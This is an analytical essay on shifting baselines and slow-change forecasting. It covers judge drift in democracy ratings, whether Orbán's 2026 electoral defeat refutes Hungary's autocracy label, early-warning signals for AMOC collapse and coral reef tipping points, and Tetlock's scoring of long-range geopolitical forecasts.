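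Each participant saw one of two charts about a fictional town. One showed winter temperatures, and the other showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. Liu and colleagues gave both charts equally strong trends. People who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more than people who saw the temperature chart did, by 0.4 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.26 to 0.54). They even thought the temperature had changed more, although their chart didn't show temperatures.

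*Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account, describes a follow-up with about 400 people. Those who saw yes/no data were more likely to report a sudden shift and agreed more about when it happened. The researchers call this an "illusion" because the underlying trend was gradual. A chart of frozen winters is therefore useful for getting people's attention, but it is a poor way to date a decline because it suggests a decisive moment that didn't exist.

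The participants also saw the town's whole history at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether yes/no events stop baselines from moving over the years. People who haven't skated for ten winters might come to see an unfrozen lake as normal. But the record of frozen winters could still be compared across decades, because water's freezing point doesn't change with people's expectations.

### How to hold a baseline still

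Fixing the reference period in writing stops it from drifting, but someone still has to choose it. Suppose the northern cod had recovered from 500,000 tons in 1975 to 750,000. The stock would then have been 50 per cent above a 1975 baseline and 70 per cent below one from the early 1960s, when it was about 2.5 million tons. A late baseline leaves out earlier losses, while an early one may depend on patchy records. Soga and Gaston point out that some ecosystems can't return to their original state, so an old baseline may be a good measure of loss but an unrealistic target. Publishing the old figures may not change many minds, because such information often has only a limited and short-lived effect.

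Judges' standards can drift even when the baseline is frozen. Judges can check for drift by scoring the same reference cases every year. V-Dem's vignettes, the invented cases that put its raters on one scale, could work if the same experts rated them repeatedly. If an expert's score for an unchanged description changes, the expert's standard has probably changed. Reference cases may also reduce the drift if they include extreme examples. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study by Levari in which widening the range of the rare category reduced or removed the effect. However, experts may repeat answers they remember, and cases written in 2000 would leave out methods governments have invented since.

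Blind re-rating uses real cases instead. Researchers remove the dates from old files, mix them with new ones and have today's judges score them all. Suppose a country scored 0.70 in 2005 and 0.60 in 2025. If today's judges give the 2005 file 0.62, stricter standards account for 0.08 of the apparent fall and real decline for only 0.02. One file proves little, because judges are inconsistent. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, it takes about 190 files to estimate the drift to within 0.03. The blinding may also fail, since an expert on Hungary will recognise its file and know what happened next.

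Publishers can also archive every version of a dataset together with its definitions. Anyone can then check whether the score for 2005 was later revised, or whether the questions changed, as some of Freedom House's did around 2006. When a definition has to change, scoring several years under both versions shows how much of any jump in scores is due to the new wording. But an archive can't reveal a change in standards if nobody has revised the old scores, so re-rating is still necessary.

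### When a standard ought to change

These remedies treat a change of standard as an error, but it can be an improvement, as Levari and colleagues accept. In their example, a shopper should count speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer shouldn't count jaywalking as assault when violent crime is rare. They take no position on whether the recent widening of concepts such as bullying and trauma is good or bad.

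When people change a standard because they have learned something, their reason usually doesn't depend on how common the cases are. If doctors lower the safe limit for lead because new studies have found harm at smaller doses, they would have had the same reason if lead poisoning were still widespread. But if they always set the limit so that 2 per cent of children exceed it, the limit will fall whenever children's exposure falls, regardless of how lead affects them.

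People who learn something should also be willing to apply it to the past. Most people today wouldn't call a country fully democratic if women couldn't vote. By that standard Switzerland, where women could not vote in national elections until 1971, deserves a lower score for 1960 than many observers would have given it then. Someone who rescored every year would find a large improvement in 1971, which they would miss if they applied the stricter standard only to recent years.

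People might stop remarking on extreme temperatures because they have adapted and suffer less from them, in which case it would be reasonable to regard those temperatures as normal. Moore and colleagues tested this by measuring the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the temperatures. This suggests that people had come to expect them without suffering less from them.

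When people still disagree about whether a revision is justified, researchers can score the whole record under both the old and new standards. If the decline appears under both, the finding doesn't depend on which standard is right.

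## Did Orbán's defeat in 2026 refute the claim that Hungary had become an autocracy?

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and a small ally won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, enough to change the constitution. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, describes how they used such majorities over the next 16 years to rewrite the constitution and the electoral system, and to choose the people who ran the Constitutional Court, the state audit office and the media regulator. *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026) explains that some rural constituencies had only 30,000 voters while urban ones had up to 90,000, so a rural vote could count three times as much as an urban one.

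Each of these changes has a date, but none marks the day Hungary stopped being a democracy, and organisations reclassified the country at different times. Freedom House lowered it from "free" to "partly free" in 2019, and in 2020 another of its reports moved it from democracy to "hybrid regime". V-Dem's 2020 report called it an electoral autocracy, a regime whose multiparty elections fall short of being free and fair. The European Parliament used the phrase "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy" in 2022 and again in November 2025.

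On 12 April 2026, Orbán lost to the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz official. Tisza won 53.18 per cent of the party-list vote and Fidesz 38.61 per cent, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026). In the final count, Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats (Szakacs, 2026, *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count*), more than the 133 needed for a two-thirds majority. Turnout was 79.6 per cent, the highest since the end of communism. Orbán conceded the same evening.

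Some commentators concluded from Orbán's defeat that Hungary had been a democracy all along. Whether they are right depends on which of these claims people meant when they called it an autocracy, and they could have meant more than one: that its institutions had worsened, that its elections were unfair, that the regime as a whole was an autocracy, or that the opposition could not win.

### What the result shows about each claim

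The claim that the opposition could not win is false. The European Conservative's *Orbán Defeat Dismantles Brussels' False Narrative About Hungary* (2026) accuses Orbán's critics of making this claim for years, and of saying that he would refuse to leave if he lost. Many of them never went that far, but the accusation has some basis. The *Journal of Democracy*'s introduction to a 2022 essay by Scheppele said that autocrats can legally rig elections and neutralise the opposition "no matter what strategy they adopt". Four years later, Scheppele described the strategy that had worked for Magyar, who spent most of two years campaigning in the countryside and won enough of it to collect the extra seats that Orbán's electoral system gives to the largest party.

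Ésik (2026), a Budapest lawyer and activist, admits in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* that much of Hungary's intelligentsia had assumed nobody could beat the regime. Laczó (2026) writes that many people had also feared the government would declare a state of emergency shortly before the vote. It didn't, and Orbán conceded earlier than expected.

Orbán's defeat is almost no evidence about whether Hungary's institutions had become worse. Courts that a government packed in its first term are still packed when it loses an election in its fourth. Even writers who reject the word "autocracy" tend to accept some of this decline. Eror, in *No, Viktor Orbán was not an 'autocrat'*, concedes that Fidesz made highly partisan appointments to the judiciary and redesigned the electoral system to favour provincial voters.

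Tisza's victory is some evidence against severe unfairness, because an opposition is less likely to win an unfair election than a fair one, but it doesn't show how large Orbán's advantages were. Unequal constituencies affect how votes turn into seats, and the result shows only that the advantage they gave his party was too small to cancel Tisza's 14.6-point lead. Biased broadcasting and government-funded campaigning affect how people vote, so the 14.6 points already include their effect. On equal terms Tisza might have led by 16 points or by 30, and nobody can tell which from the result.

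Direct observation is better evidence. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports what election monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found. They assessed voting positively in 99 per cent of the polling stations they visited and found that voters had a "genuine choice". They also found "no level playing field", because Fidesz had misused public office and state resources and public broadcasters clearly favoured it. These findings were published the day after the vote, but the Council of Europe's assembly had made the same complaint about the playing field in September 2025, when nobody knew who would win.

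Tisza won 71 per cent of the seats with 53 per cent of the vote, but that doesn't show that the system was neutral. Kelemen (2026) argues in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* that Orbán gave the largest party a big seat bonus because he expected his opponents to stay divided. When they united behind Magyar, Tisza got the bonus.

### Level and irreversibility

The remaining claim, that Hungary was an autocracy, can be about level, meaning how much power the rulers held at a given time and how well anyone could check it. It can also be about irreversibility, meaning that ordinary politics can no longer undo the damage. The distinction also applies to the northern cod, which began to recover after 1977. The recovery showed that the decline was still reversible at that point, but not that the stock had never fallen.

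Autocrats have lost votes before. The Astral Codex Ten post *Orban Was Bad, Even Though We Don't Have A Perfect Word* mentions Augusto Pinochet, who lost in Chile in 1988 and left office in 1990, and Slobodan Milošević, who lost in Serbia in 2000 and resigned after mass protests. Few people would conclude that Pinochet's Chile had been a democracy. Végh's *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* explains that regimes like Orbán's are vulnerable because they rely on elections to look legitimate, and large-scale fraud or open repression would destroy that appearance. In Hungary, either might also have driven away foreign investors.

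In *Was Hungary a Democracy All Along?*, Kapelner compares three diagnoses that scholars had given of Hungary before the election: illiberal democracy, electoral autocracy, and a hybrid of democracy and autocracy. Kapelner argues that Orbán's defeat can't show which is right, because each can explain it.

However, several theories can all explain an event but give it different probabilities. Suppose a ruling party that loses an election hands over power 98 per cent of the time in a democracy and 50 per cent of the time in an electoral autocracy. A peaceful handover is then about twice as likely under democracy, so someone who had put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of autocracy should lower them to about 2 to 1. These percentages are invented, but on any plausible figures Orbán's concession should make people somewhat less confident that Hungary was an autocracy. If an autocracy is by definition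 a regime whose rulers won't leave when they lose, the concession refutes that claim.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the definition of democracy, which is Kapelner's main point. On a minimalist view, democracy exists to transfer power peacefully, and Hungary did quite well. The political theorist Samuel Bagg holds that it exists to disperse power, and by that standard, in Kapelner's judgment, Orbán's regime "failed miserably". Kapelner concludes that collecting data won't settle whether Hungary was a democracy. Data can't settle which definition to use, but the conclusion goes too far if it means that data are of little use once a definition is chosen. Anyone who accepts Bagg's view can find out who controlled the courts, the prosecutors and the television stations.

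### A rule that waits for the incumbent to lose

The political scientist Adam Przeworski and three colleagues tried to avoid such arguments in *Classifying Political Regimes* (Alvarez, Cheibub and colleagues, 1996) with a rule that uses only observable facts. A country counts as a democracy only if voters elect the legislature, voters or their elected representatives choose the head of government, and more than one party competes. The rulers must also be willing to leave when they lose, which nobody can observe while they keep winning.

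A popular party that would accept defeat looks the same as a party that holds elections only because it is sure to win them. To tell them apart, Alvarez and colleagues look for alternation, a change of power through an election. If a party has held office for more than two terms and has never lost, they classify the regime as a dictatorship for the time being. If the party later loses and leaves, they reclassify its years in power as democratic.

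Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland (2010), who updated the classification in *Democracy and dictatorship revisited*, illustrate the rule with three countries:

- In Japan, the Liberal Democratic Party governed from 1955 until it lost in 1993 and left office. They classify Japan as a democracy for the whole period.
- In Malaysia, the ruling party failed to win an absolute majority of votes in 1969. The government closed parliament and rewrote the constitution, so they classify Malaysia as a dictatorship even before 1969.
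- In Botswana, one party had won all eight elections since independence in 1966. They classified Botswana as a dictatorship but marked it as a possible mistake.

Botswana's ruling party finally lost in 2024 and handed over power. A forecaster asked in 1990 whether Botswana was a democracy would have had to wait 34 years for an answer under this rule.

The reclassification goes back only to the last change in the broad electoral rules, which Cheibub and colleagues define as "who votes, how votes are counted, and who counts the votes". Mexico's ruling party lost the presidency in 2000 after some seven decades in power. In 1996 it had given up control of the body that runs elections, but the outgoing president had taken office before that change, so Cheibub and colleagues date Mexican democracy from 2000.

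Under this rule, Hungary would have looked like a dictatorship at the start of 2026, because Fidesz had been in office for four terms without losing. Orbán had accepted defeat in 2002, but under an older electoral system. How the rule would classify those four terms depends on how one regards two amendments made after Fidesz's last victory, in 2022. The government took away the votes of some parties' delegates on the National Election Commission and redrew more than a third of the constituencies. If these amendments changed who counts the votes and how, Hungary resembles Mexico and became a democracy in 2026. If they were minor adjustments, Hungary resembles Japan and was a democracy for most or all of Orbán's time in office. Przeworski and colleagues designed the rule to exclude subjective judgment, but here the classification of more than a decade depends on a judgment about two amendments.

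Alvarez and colleagues call reclassifying the past "clearly not a very satisfactory solution", since rulers who accept defeat in one year might have refused it earlier. Orbán's concession after losing by 14.6 points doesn't show that he would have conceded a narrow defeat in 2018. The rule can also distort research. Knutsen and Wig (2015) point out in *Government Turnover and the Effects of Regime Type* that economic growth helps governments win elections, so the rule counts some fast-growing young democracies as dictatorships. This makes democracy look worse for the economy than it is.

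In *Probabilistic Democracy*, Bas and Stone keep the idea that democratic rulers step down when they lose an election, but estimate the probability that a given government would do so. This works better for judging a slow decline, because researchers can estimate the probability before the incumbent loses and lower it as evidence of decline accumulates.

### What people predicted before the vote

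The polls were accurate. Ésik reports that Medián, an independent polling firm, had forecast such a result for months, and that the government's supporters ridiculed the pollsters. The last poll by another firm, Publicus, was off by an average of 0.73 percentage points per party, according to PolitPro's *Hungary's General Election* (2026). But polls measure how people intend to vote, so they couldn't show whether Orbán would leave office if he lost, and the diagnosis of autocracy depended more on that.

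Past cases supported different forecasts. Using data from 1950 to 1990, Alvarez and colleagues put the probability of alternation in power at 12.1 per cent where one party held more than two-thirds of the seats, as Fidesz did. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) found that most presidents and prime ministers who had eroded democracy do leave office. Neither finding gives the probability of losing a particular election, but a forecaster who started from the first would have thought Orbán much safer than one who started from the second.

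Two years before the vote, Przeworski (2024) wrote in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* that as democratic backsliding advances, the opposition "becomes unable to win elections", or to take office if it does win. By that standard, the process in Hungary had not reached its final stage.

Most of the other arguments about what the defeat meant were made after it. If Orbán had won again, his defenders could have said that he was popular, and his critics that he had rigged the vote. When he lost, his defenders said this proved Hungary was democratic, and his critics said exceptional turnout had overcome an unfair system. Since each side could explain either result, Lakatos would ask both for a new prediction. Kapelner describes an argument that the difficulty of beating Orbán confirms that the regime was autocratic or hybrid. That difficulty may be evidence of unfairness, but it would have been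 evidence whoever won. The defeat can confirm the diagnosis only if a victory would have counted against it, and few of Orbán's critics would have treated a victory that way.

The claim that Hungary had become an autocracy can still be tested by whether the damage to its institutions is reversible. Scheppele (2026) describes the obstacles to reversing it in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, published in July. The 15 judges of the Constitutional Court serve 12-year terms, and only five of those terms end within four years. The Fiscal Council has three members, all appointed in the Orbán era, and two of them can block the national budget. If parliament hasn't adopted a budget by 31 March, the president can dissolve it and call new elections.

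Scheppele also cites research on countries that tried to recover from a turn towards autocracy. Of 39 democracies that had broken down completely, 33 became democracies again. But over the past 30 years, 90 per cent of the democracies that recovered suffered another autocratic episode within five years. That percentage depends on how large a setback counts as an episode, so a forecast for Hungary should specify the size in advance, and could then be checked by April 2031. An earlier and narrower test is the budget deadline of 31 March 2027, which will show whether the officials Orbán appointed use their power to bring down an elected government.

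## Can warning signs show that a tipping point is near?

Nobody could be sure that Hungarian voters were still able to remove their government until they did so in April 2026. For some physical systems, scientists hope to learn in advance how close a tipping point is by measuring how quickly the system recovers from small disturbances. One ambitious study used this method to estimate when a major circulation in the Atlantic Ocean would collapse.

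### Why recovery slows down

A marble in a deep bowl rolls back quickly when someone nudges it. If one side of the bowl slowly flattens, the marble takes longer to return, and once that side has gone it rolls away. The simplest equation that behaves like this is

d*x*/d*t* = *r* − *x*²

where *x* is the state of the system, such as the strength of a current, and *r* is the margin left before the threshold. While *r* is positive, the system settles at *x* = √*r*. If something pushes it a small distance *y* from there, substituting √*r* + *y* into the equation gives

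d*y*/d*t* = −2√*r* *y* − *y*²

For a small push, the *y*² term has little effect, so the disturbance shrinks at the rate λ = 2√*r*. As the margin shrinks to zero, so does the recovery rate. When the margin reaches zero, the resting state disappears and the system moves to a different one. Mathematicians call this disappearance a fold bifurcation, and they call the slowing recovery before it critical slowing down.

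Nobody can nudge an ocean, but the weather disturbs it constantly, and slow recovery affects the resulting fluctuations. Thompson and Sieber (2010), in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, describe how to estimate the recovery rate from them. If σ is the strength of the random shocks and Δ*t* the time between readings, then

correlation between successive readings = exp(−λΔ*t*)

variance = σ²/(2λ)

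When the recovery rate λ falls from 1.0 to 0.2 a year, the correlation between one year and the next rises from 0.37 to 0.82, and the variance grows fivefold. Much of last year's disturbance remains when this year's arrives, so successive readings are more alike and the swings are larger. Rising correlation and variance are the most common early-warning signals.

The warning signs appear late because the recovery rate, λ, is proportional to the square root of the margin. Halfway to the threshold, the rate has fallen only from 1.0 to 0.71, and the correlation has risen only from 0.37 to 0.49. By the time the rate has fallen to 0.2, the system has used up 96 per cent of its margin.

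An analyst can also use the equation to estimate when the tipping point will come, but the estimate is very sensitive to errors in the recovery rate. The square of the recovery rate, λ², is 4*r*, so if the margin shrinks at a constant pace, λ² falls in a straight line that can be extended to zero. Suppose the rate has dropped from 1.0 to 0.8 over 50 years. Its square has dropped from 1 to 0.64 and will reach zero after another 89 years. If the rate had dropped only to 0.9, the wait would be 213 years. Even with frequent readings, 50 years of data give a recovery rate near 1.0 with a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to distinguish these cases.

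The method has some support from the distant past. Thompson and Sieber report a study of eight ancient climate shifts, including the end of the last ice age and the drying of North Africa about 5,000 years ago. The correlation rose before all eight. But the study used only cases chosen because a shift occurred, so it can't show how often the correlation rises when no shift follows.

### A date for the Atlantic

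The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface and returns colder water south at depth. Cooling makes the water dense enough to sink in the north, and its salt adds to the density. Fresh water from rain or melting ice dilutes the salt, so less water sinks. The circulation then weakens and brings less salt north, which makes the northern water even fresher. In models this feedback can shut the circulation down, but *Atlantic overturning* (2023) calls it unclear whether the real circulation can flip between "on" and "off".

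In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) estimated when the circulation might collapse. Instruments have measured it continuously only since 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 instead. They took the average for the subpolar gyre, a region of the North Atlantic that tends to cool when the circulation weakens, and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. They then calculated the variance and the correlation between successive values in 50-year windows. Both had risen above their normal range in the windows centred on about 1970.

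To estimate when the circulation would reach its threshold, they assumed that it was stable at first and then began approaching the threshold at a constant pace, and that the fold equation describes it throughout. In the best fit, the approach starts in 1924 and the circulation reaches the threshold in 2065, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the latter date of 2037 to 2109.

That interval has changed more than once. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave 2034 to 2128 in their preprint and 2025 to 2095 in the published article. Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050* carried a press release saying the collapse could come at any time from 2025. In September 2024 the two researchers posted a notice of two coding errors, and in August 2025 the journal published their *Author Correction*.

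The warning is also of limited use in their model. With the fitted parameters, a 50-year record of variance becomes a reliable signal only about 60 years before the threshold. From about 20 years before the threshold, a random shock would tip the circulation within 50 years on average, so it might well collapse before reaching the threshold.

### How far the date moves

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, applied the same method to other records. With the same definition of the temperature index, the estimated tipping date ranged from the 2000s in one dataset to the 3000s in another. With other indices that oceanographers use for the circulation, the estimates extended beyond the year 4700.

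One reason is that few ships measured the sea in the nineteenth century. The dataset that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used fills the gaps with values close to the average, which makes the early decades look less variable than they were. The recorded variance grew as measurements became more common, so at least part of the apparent warning signal comes from the change in measurement.

Ben-Yami and colleagues also simulated 10,000 records from a system with a downward trend and increasingly persistent shocks but no tipping point. The method gave a tipping date for every record because it assumes that a tipping point exists.

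Several of the same researchers revisited the corrected analysis in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the fold equation with a slightly more general one that allows a tipping point but doesn't require it. The new equation fitted the temperatures at least as well, and its best fit was a smooth weakening with no tipping. They then simulated records from this smooth version and applied the original method to them, which typically dated the collapse to the middle of this century. A mid-century estimate is therefore weak evidence that a collapse is coming, because the method would produce about the same date even if none were.

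Part of the disagreement concerns the confidence interval for the tipping date. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's fitting procedure penalises low values of a parameter that sets the system's time scale. Morr and colleagues found that this penalty keeps the interval narrow. In one simulated system that reached its threshold in the year 3924, the 95 per cent interval almost never included the true date.

| Change to the corrected analysis | Source | 95 per cent range for the tipping date |
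|---|---|---|
| None | Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen | 2037–2109 |
| Subtract the global average once instead of twice | Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen | 2075–2288 |
| Remove the penalty | Morr and colleagues | 2042–2834 |
| Replace the penalty with a weaker assumption | Morr and colleagues | 2055–2512 |
| Use the more general equation | Morr and colleagues | Best fit has no tipping |

None of this shows that the circulation is safe. Ben-Yami and colleagues consider the evidence that it has lost stability much stronger than the evidence for any predicted tipping date. Researchers can assess a past loss of stability without knowing where the threshold is or how fast the climate will change.

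The dated forecast would also be hard to refute, because it assumes that the pressure on the circulation keeps growing at its historical pace. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that the warming effect of carbon dioxide would continue its past linear rise only under an extreme scenario, with no climate policy and a fast-growing fossil-fuel economy. If emissions turn out lower and the circulation still flows in 2110, defenders of the forecast can fairly say that its assumption was never met.

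### What counts as a collapse

In Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's equation, a collapse means that the Atlantic circulation's present state ceases to exist, though they accept that the real change might be only partial. *Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements* describes the collapsed state as one in which the circulation stops. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026) uses the IPCC's broader definition of tipping, in which a system reorganises, "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", so the circulation could tip without stopping.

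These differences help explain some contradictory headlines. In February 2025 *Nature* published a modelling study in which the circulation weakened but did not collapse this century, even under extreme climate change, because the Southern Ocean kept it going. Science Media Centre Spain's *A collapse of the AMOC in this century is unlikely* (2025) presented this as contradicting forecasts of a collapse around 2050. The oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf (2025), in *How will media report on this new AMOC study?*, blamed the *Nature* paper's title and the press releases for confusing messages. In another study that year, later amended in a *Corrigendum* (2025), Drijfhout and colleagues projected that the northern part of the overturning would shut down after 2100. Both results can be right, since they concern different periods and parts of the circulation.

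The IPCC's 2021 report found that the circulation did not collapse abruptly before 2100 in any of the latest generation of climate models, but the IPCC was less confident in this than in its earlier reports. The models may make the circulation too stable. Chance can also affect whether it collapses. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) cites an experiment in which the circulation collapsed in two of ten runs that differed only in their natural variability. That suggests a probability of 20 per cent for that model and scenario, but with only ten runs the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3 to 56 per cent.

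Recent evidence also conflicts on whether the Atlantic overturning circulation is weakening. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) simulated a collapse in a detailed ocean model and found that the Gulf Stream jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites show no such jump, but they do show a gradual northward drift since 1993, which van Westen and Dijkstra treat as indirect evidence that the circulation is weakening. In September 2026, *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* used temperature and other indirect measures and reached the opposite conclusion.

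Direct measurements can't settle this yet. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic* cites an estimate that detecting a decline takes 29 to 67 years of data from the instruments installed in 2004, so the wait would last until some time between 2033 and 2071. By 2071, almost half of the predicted window of 2037 to 2109 would have passed. The statistical warning signals may take even longer. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports that in a climate model, the signals gave up to 250 years' warning, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

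Some researchers therefore look for signals tied to the physics of the collapse. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) found that the standard signals in their simulated collapse depended on which years they analysed. They propose tracking how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reached a minimum before the simulated collapse. Estimates suggest that the real ocean is heading the same way. This signal at least has a known connection to the feedback that would cause the collapse, but it can only indicate that the circulation is moving towards collapse, not when it would happen.

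### Tipping without a warning, and warnings without tipping

Critical slowing down is a feature of one kind of tipping, in which slow pressure removes the system's resting state. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes two others. In noise-induced tipping, a random shock throws the system into another state while the original one still exists. A kick sends the marble out of the bowl, though the bowl may not have changed. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change faster than the system can follow. The bowl slides sideways so quickly that the marble ends up outside it, although the marble would have stayed in if the bowl had moved the same distance slowly.

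Rate-induced tipping is a particular worry for the climate because greenhouse gases are building up quickly compared with how fast the deep ocean responds. A threshold stated only as a level, such as an amount of warming, would then be misleading, because the same level could be safe or disastrous depending on how fast the world reached it. Fast change also delays the warning signs. In Lohmann's simulations of the fold equation, correlation and variance rose sharply only after the system had passed the threshold.

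The change that follows a warning sign may also be smaller than the word "collapse" suggests. Lohmann describes a simple Atlantic model with separate eastern and western regions in the north, where the circulation can stop in one and continue in the other. Simulations of the Greenland ice sheet have found stable states in which only its northern or only its southern part survives. A system with several such states could pass through a series of small tipping points that together look like a gradual decline. Slowing down before the first one wouldn't show how large the coming change would be.

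Warning signals can also appear without any tipping. Variance can rise because a natural oscillation has changed, or because a system has become more sensitive without having a threshold. Studies of simulated collapses found that variability decreased in about as many places as it increased. Researchers who search enough places and variables will find a warning somewhere.

The same early-warning signals can precede a major collapse or a minor rearrangement, and only a realistic model of the system can show which to expect. Lohmann calls this a catch-22, because the signals appealed to scientists by seeming to work without such a model.

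Forecasters of earthquakes and market crashes can test their methods on earlier ones. Nobody has seen human emissions tip a major part of the climate, so Lohmann describes predicting this as a "zero-shot" problem. Ancient shifts are an imperfect substitute, partly because they can be hard to date. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* (2024) found that the North African climate flickered between wet and dry for more than a thousand years before it dried out. The flickering was a clear warning, but it also made the tipping hard to date, so a forecast of the date could not be scored exactly even thousands of years later.

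### Do ecosystems have thresholds?

Some lakes flip from clear to murky, and savannas and forests can exist under the same rainfall, but such cases may be unusual. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for tipping, discusses a 2020 analysis by Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues that combined 36 earlier syntheses covering more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change. The analysis rarely detected thresholds, and the effects mostly grew as the pressure increased.

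That doesn't prove that thresholds are rare. Hillebrand and colleagues found in simulations that even a little natural variation could hide a threshold. Pooling can hide thresholds too. If 1,000 reefs each died abruptly at their own level of warming, with those levels spread evenly between 1 and 2°C, the number of living reefs would fall in a straight line, and the total would not show that every reef had a sharp threshold.

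Researchers disagree about whether warning signs show that warm-water coral reefs are near a tipping point. In October 2025 the *Global Tipping Points Report*, by about 160 scientists, said that these reefs were crossing theirs. It put the threshold at 1.2°C of global warming, with a range of 1.0 to 1.5°C, and current warming at about 1.4°C. Since 2023, heat severe enough to bleach corals had affected more than 80 per cent of the world's reef area. Bleached corals have lost the algae that feed them, and they may die or recover.

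Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, agreed that reefs were declining but disputed that they had reached a global tipping point. He pointed to signs that corals can adapt and argued that some reefs could remain viable at 2°C of warming. The two sides accept the same bleaching figures but disagree about how much corals can adapt and whether one threshold can describe reefs worldwide.

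The report's numbers support a weaker claim than the one it announced. Warming of 1.4°C is above the central estimate of the threshold but within the range, so the reefs have probably crossed it, if a single threshold exists. A proper test would require warming to stay at 1.4°C for decades while researchers watched whether the reefs disappeared. The world will almost certainly get warmer instead, and the extra warming could then be the cause of later losses. The claim that reefs crossed their threshold by 2025 may therefore never be clearly confirmed or refuted, even if most reefs die. Mumby's claim will be easier to test if warming reaches 2°C, provided someone first defines "viable", for example as a minimum share of the seabed covered by living coral.

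Crossing a tipping point is also different from passing a point of no return. Hastings and colleagues stress that ecosystems can change slowly after they tip, and that quick action could still rescue a coral system already on its way to another state. The *Global Tipping Points Report* likewise called for bringing temperatures back down. Someone who hears only that reefs have tipped could easily conclude that it is too late to protect them.

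### What carries over to societies

According to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), the idea of a tipping point came from observations of abrupt social change, and climate scientists borrowed it. The different kinds of tipping also help in thinking about societies. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, in which a shock brings down a weakened system, resembles noise-induced tipping. A government that dismantles courts and newspapers faster than its opponents can organise may succeed where a slower one would fail, which resembles rate-induced tipping.

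The formulas apply much less well to democracies. Physicists have good reasons to expect a feedback between salt and sinking water, but no one has an equation for how a democracy recovers from an attack on its courts. Nobody knows whether the pressure on a democracy grows steadily either, and without that assumption a trend can't be extrapolated to a date. Citizens may also act on a published forecast and help prevent the collapse it predicts.

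Political records are too short as well. Suppose a democracy index has a recovery rate of 1.0 a year in one half-century and is halfway to a threshold in the next. The correlation between successive years would rise by 0.13, but with 50 yearly readings in each period, the standard error of that difference is 0.18, so a century of data would probably not be enough to detect the rise. Changes in measurement could also produce a false signal, as they did for the Atlantic. If experts become more inclined to repeat last year's score, the correlation will rise even if the country hasn't changed.

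Researchers could instead directly measure how long a country takes to recover from a particular kind of damage. If emergency powers used to lapse within months of a crisis and now last for years, that suggests resistance has weakened, whether or not there is a threshold ahead. The comparison works only for crises of similar size, and a country may have just a few of those in a generation.

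## How well have slow political and social changes been forecast?

Most old long-range forecasts are too vague to score, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some precise ones. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people and also asked about national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the second group's 25-year deadline passed in 2022.

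Tetlock and colleagues chose questions about "slow-motion variables", which rarely change and whose causes experts partly understand. They wanted to avoid questions that nobody can answer, such as who will be the American president in 25 years, and questions that require no expertise, such as whether Iceland is likely to build a nuclear bomb. A nuclear question resolved "yes" if a country officially declared that it had nuclear weapons and had verifiably tested one. A border question resolved "yes" if a region broke away or a boundary moved. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions (12 per cent) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23 per cent) resolved "yes".

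The forecasters chose their probabilities from an 11-point scale, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Those who had specialised in a topic or written about it counted as experts on it.

| Average Brier score, all periods (lower is better) | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Always giving the base rate | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.08 | 0.15 |

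Both groups beat the base rates in the third row, which is impressive because those are the rates that later occurred, and nobody could have known them in advance. On nuclear weapons, the experts also clearly beat the non-experts. Over 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9 per cent to the others, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 per cent. When experts put the probability above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for non-experts.

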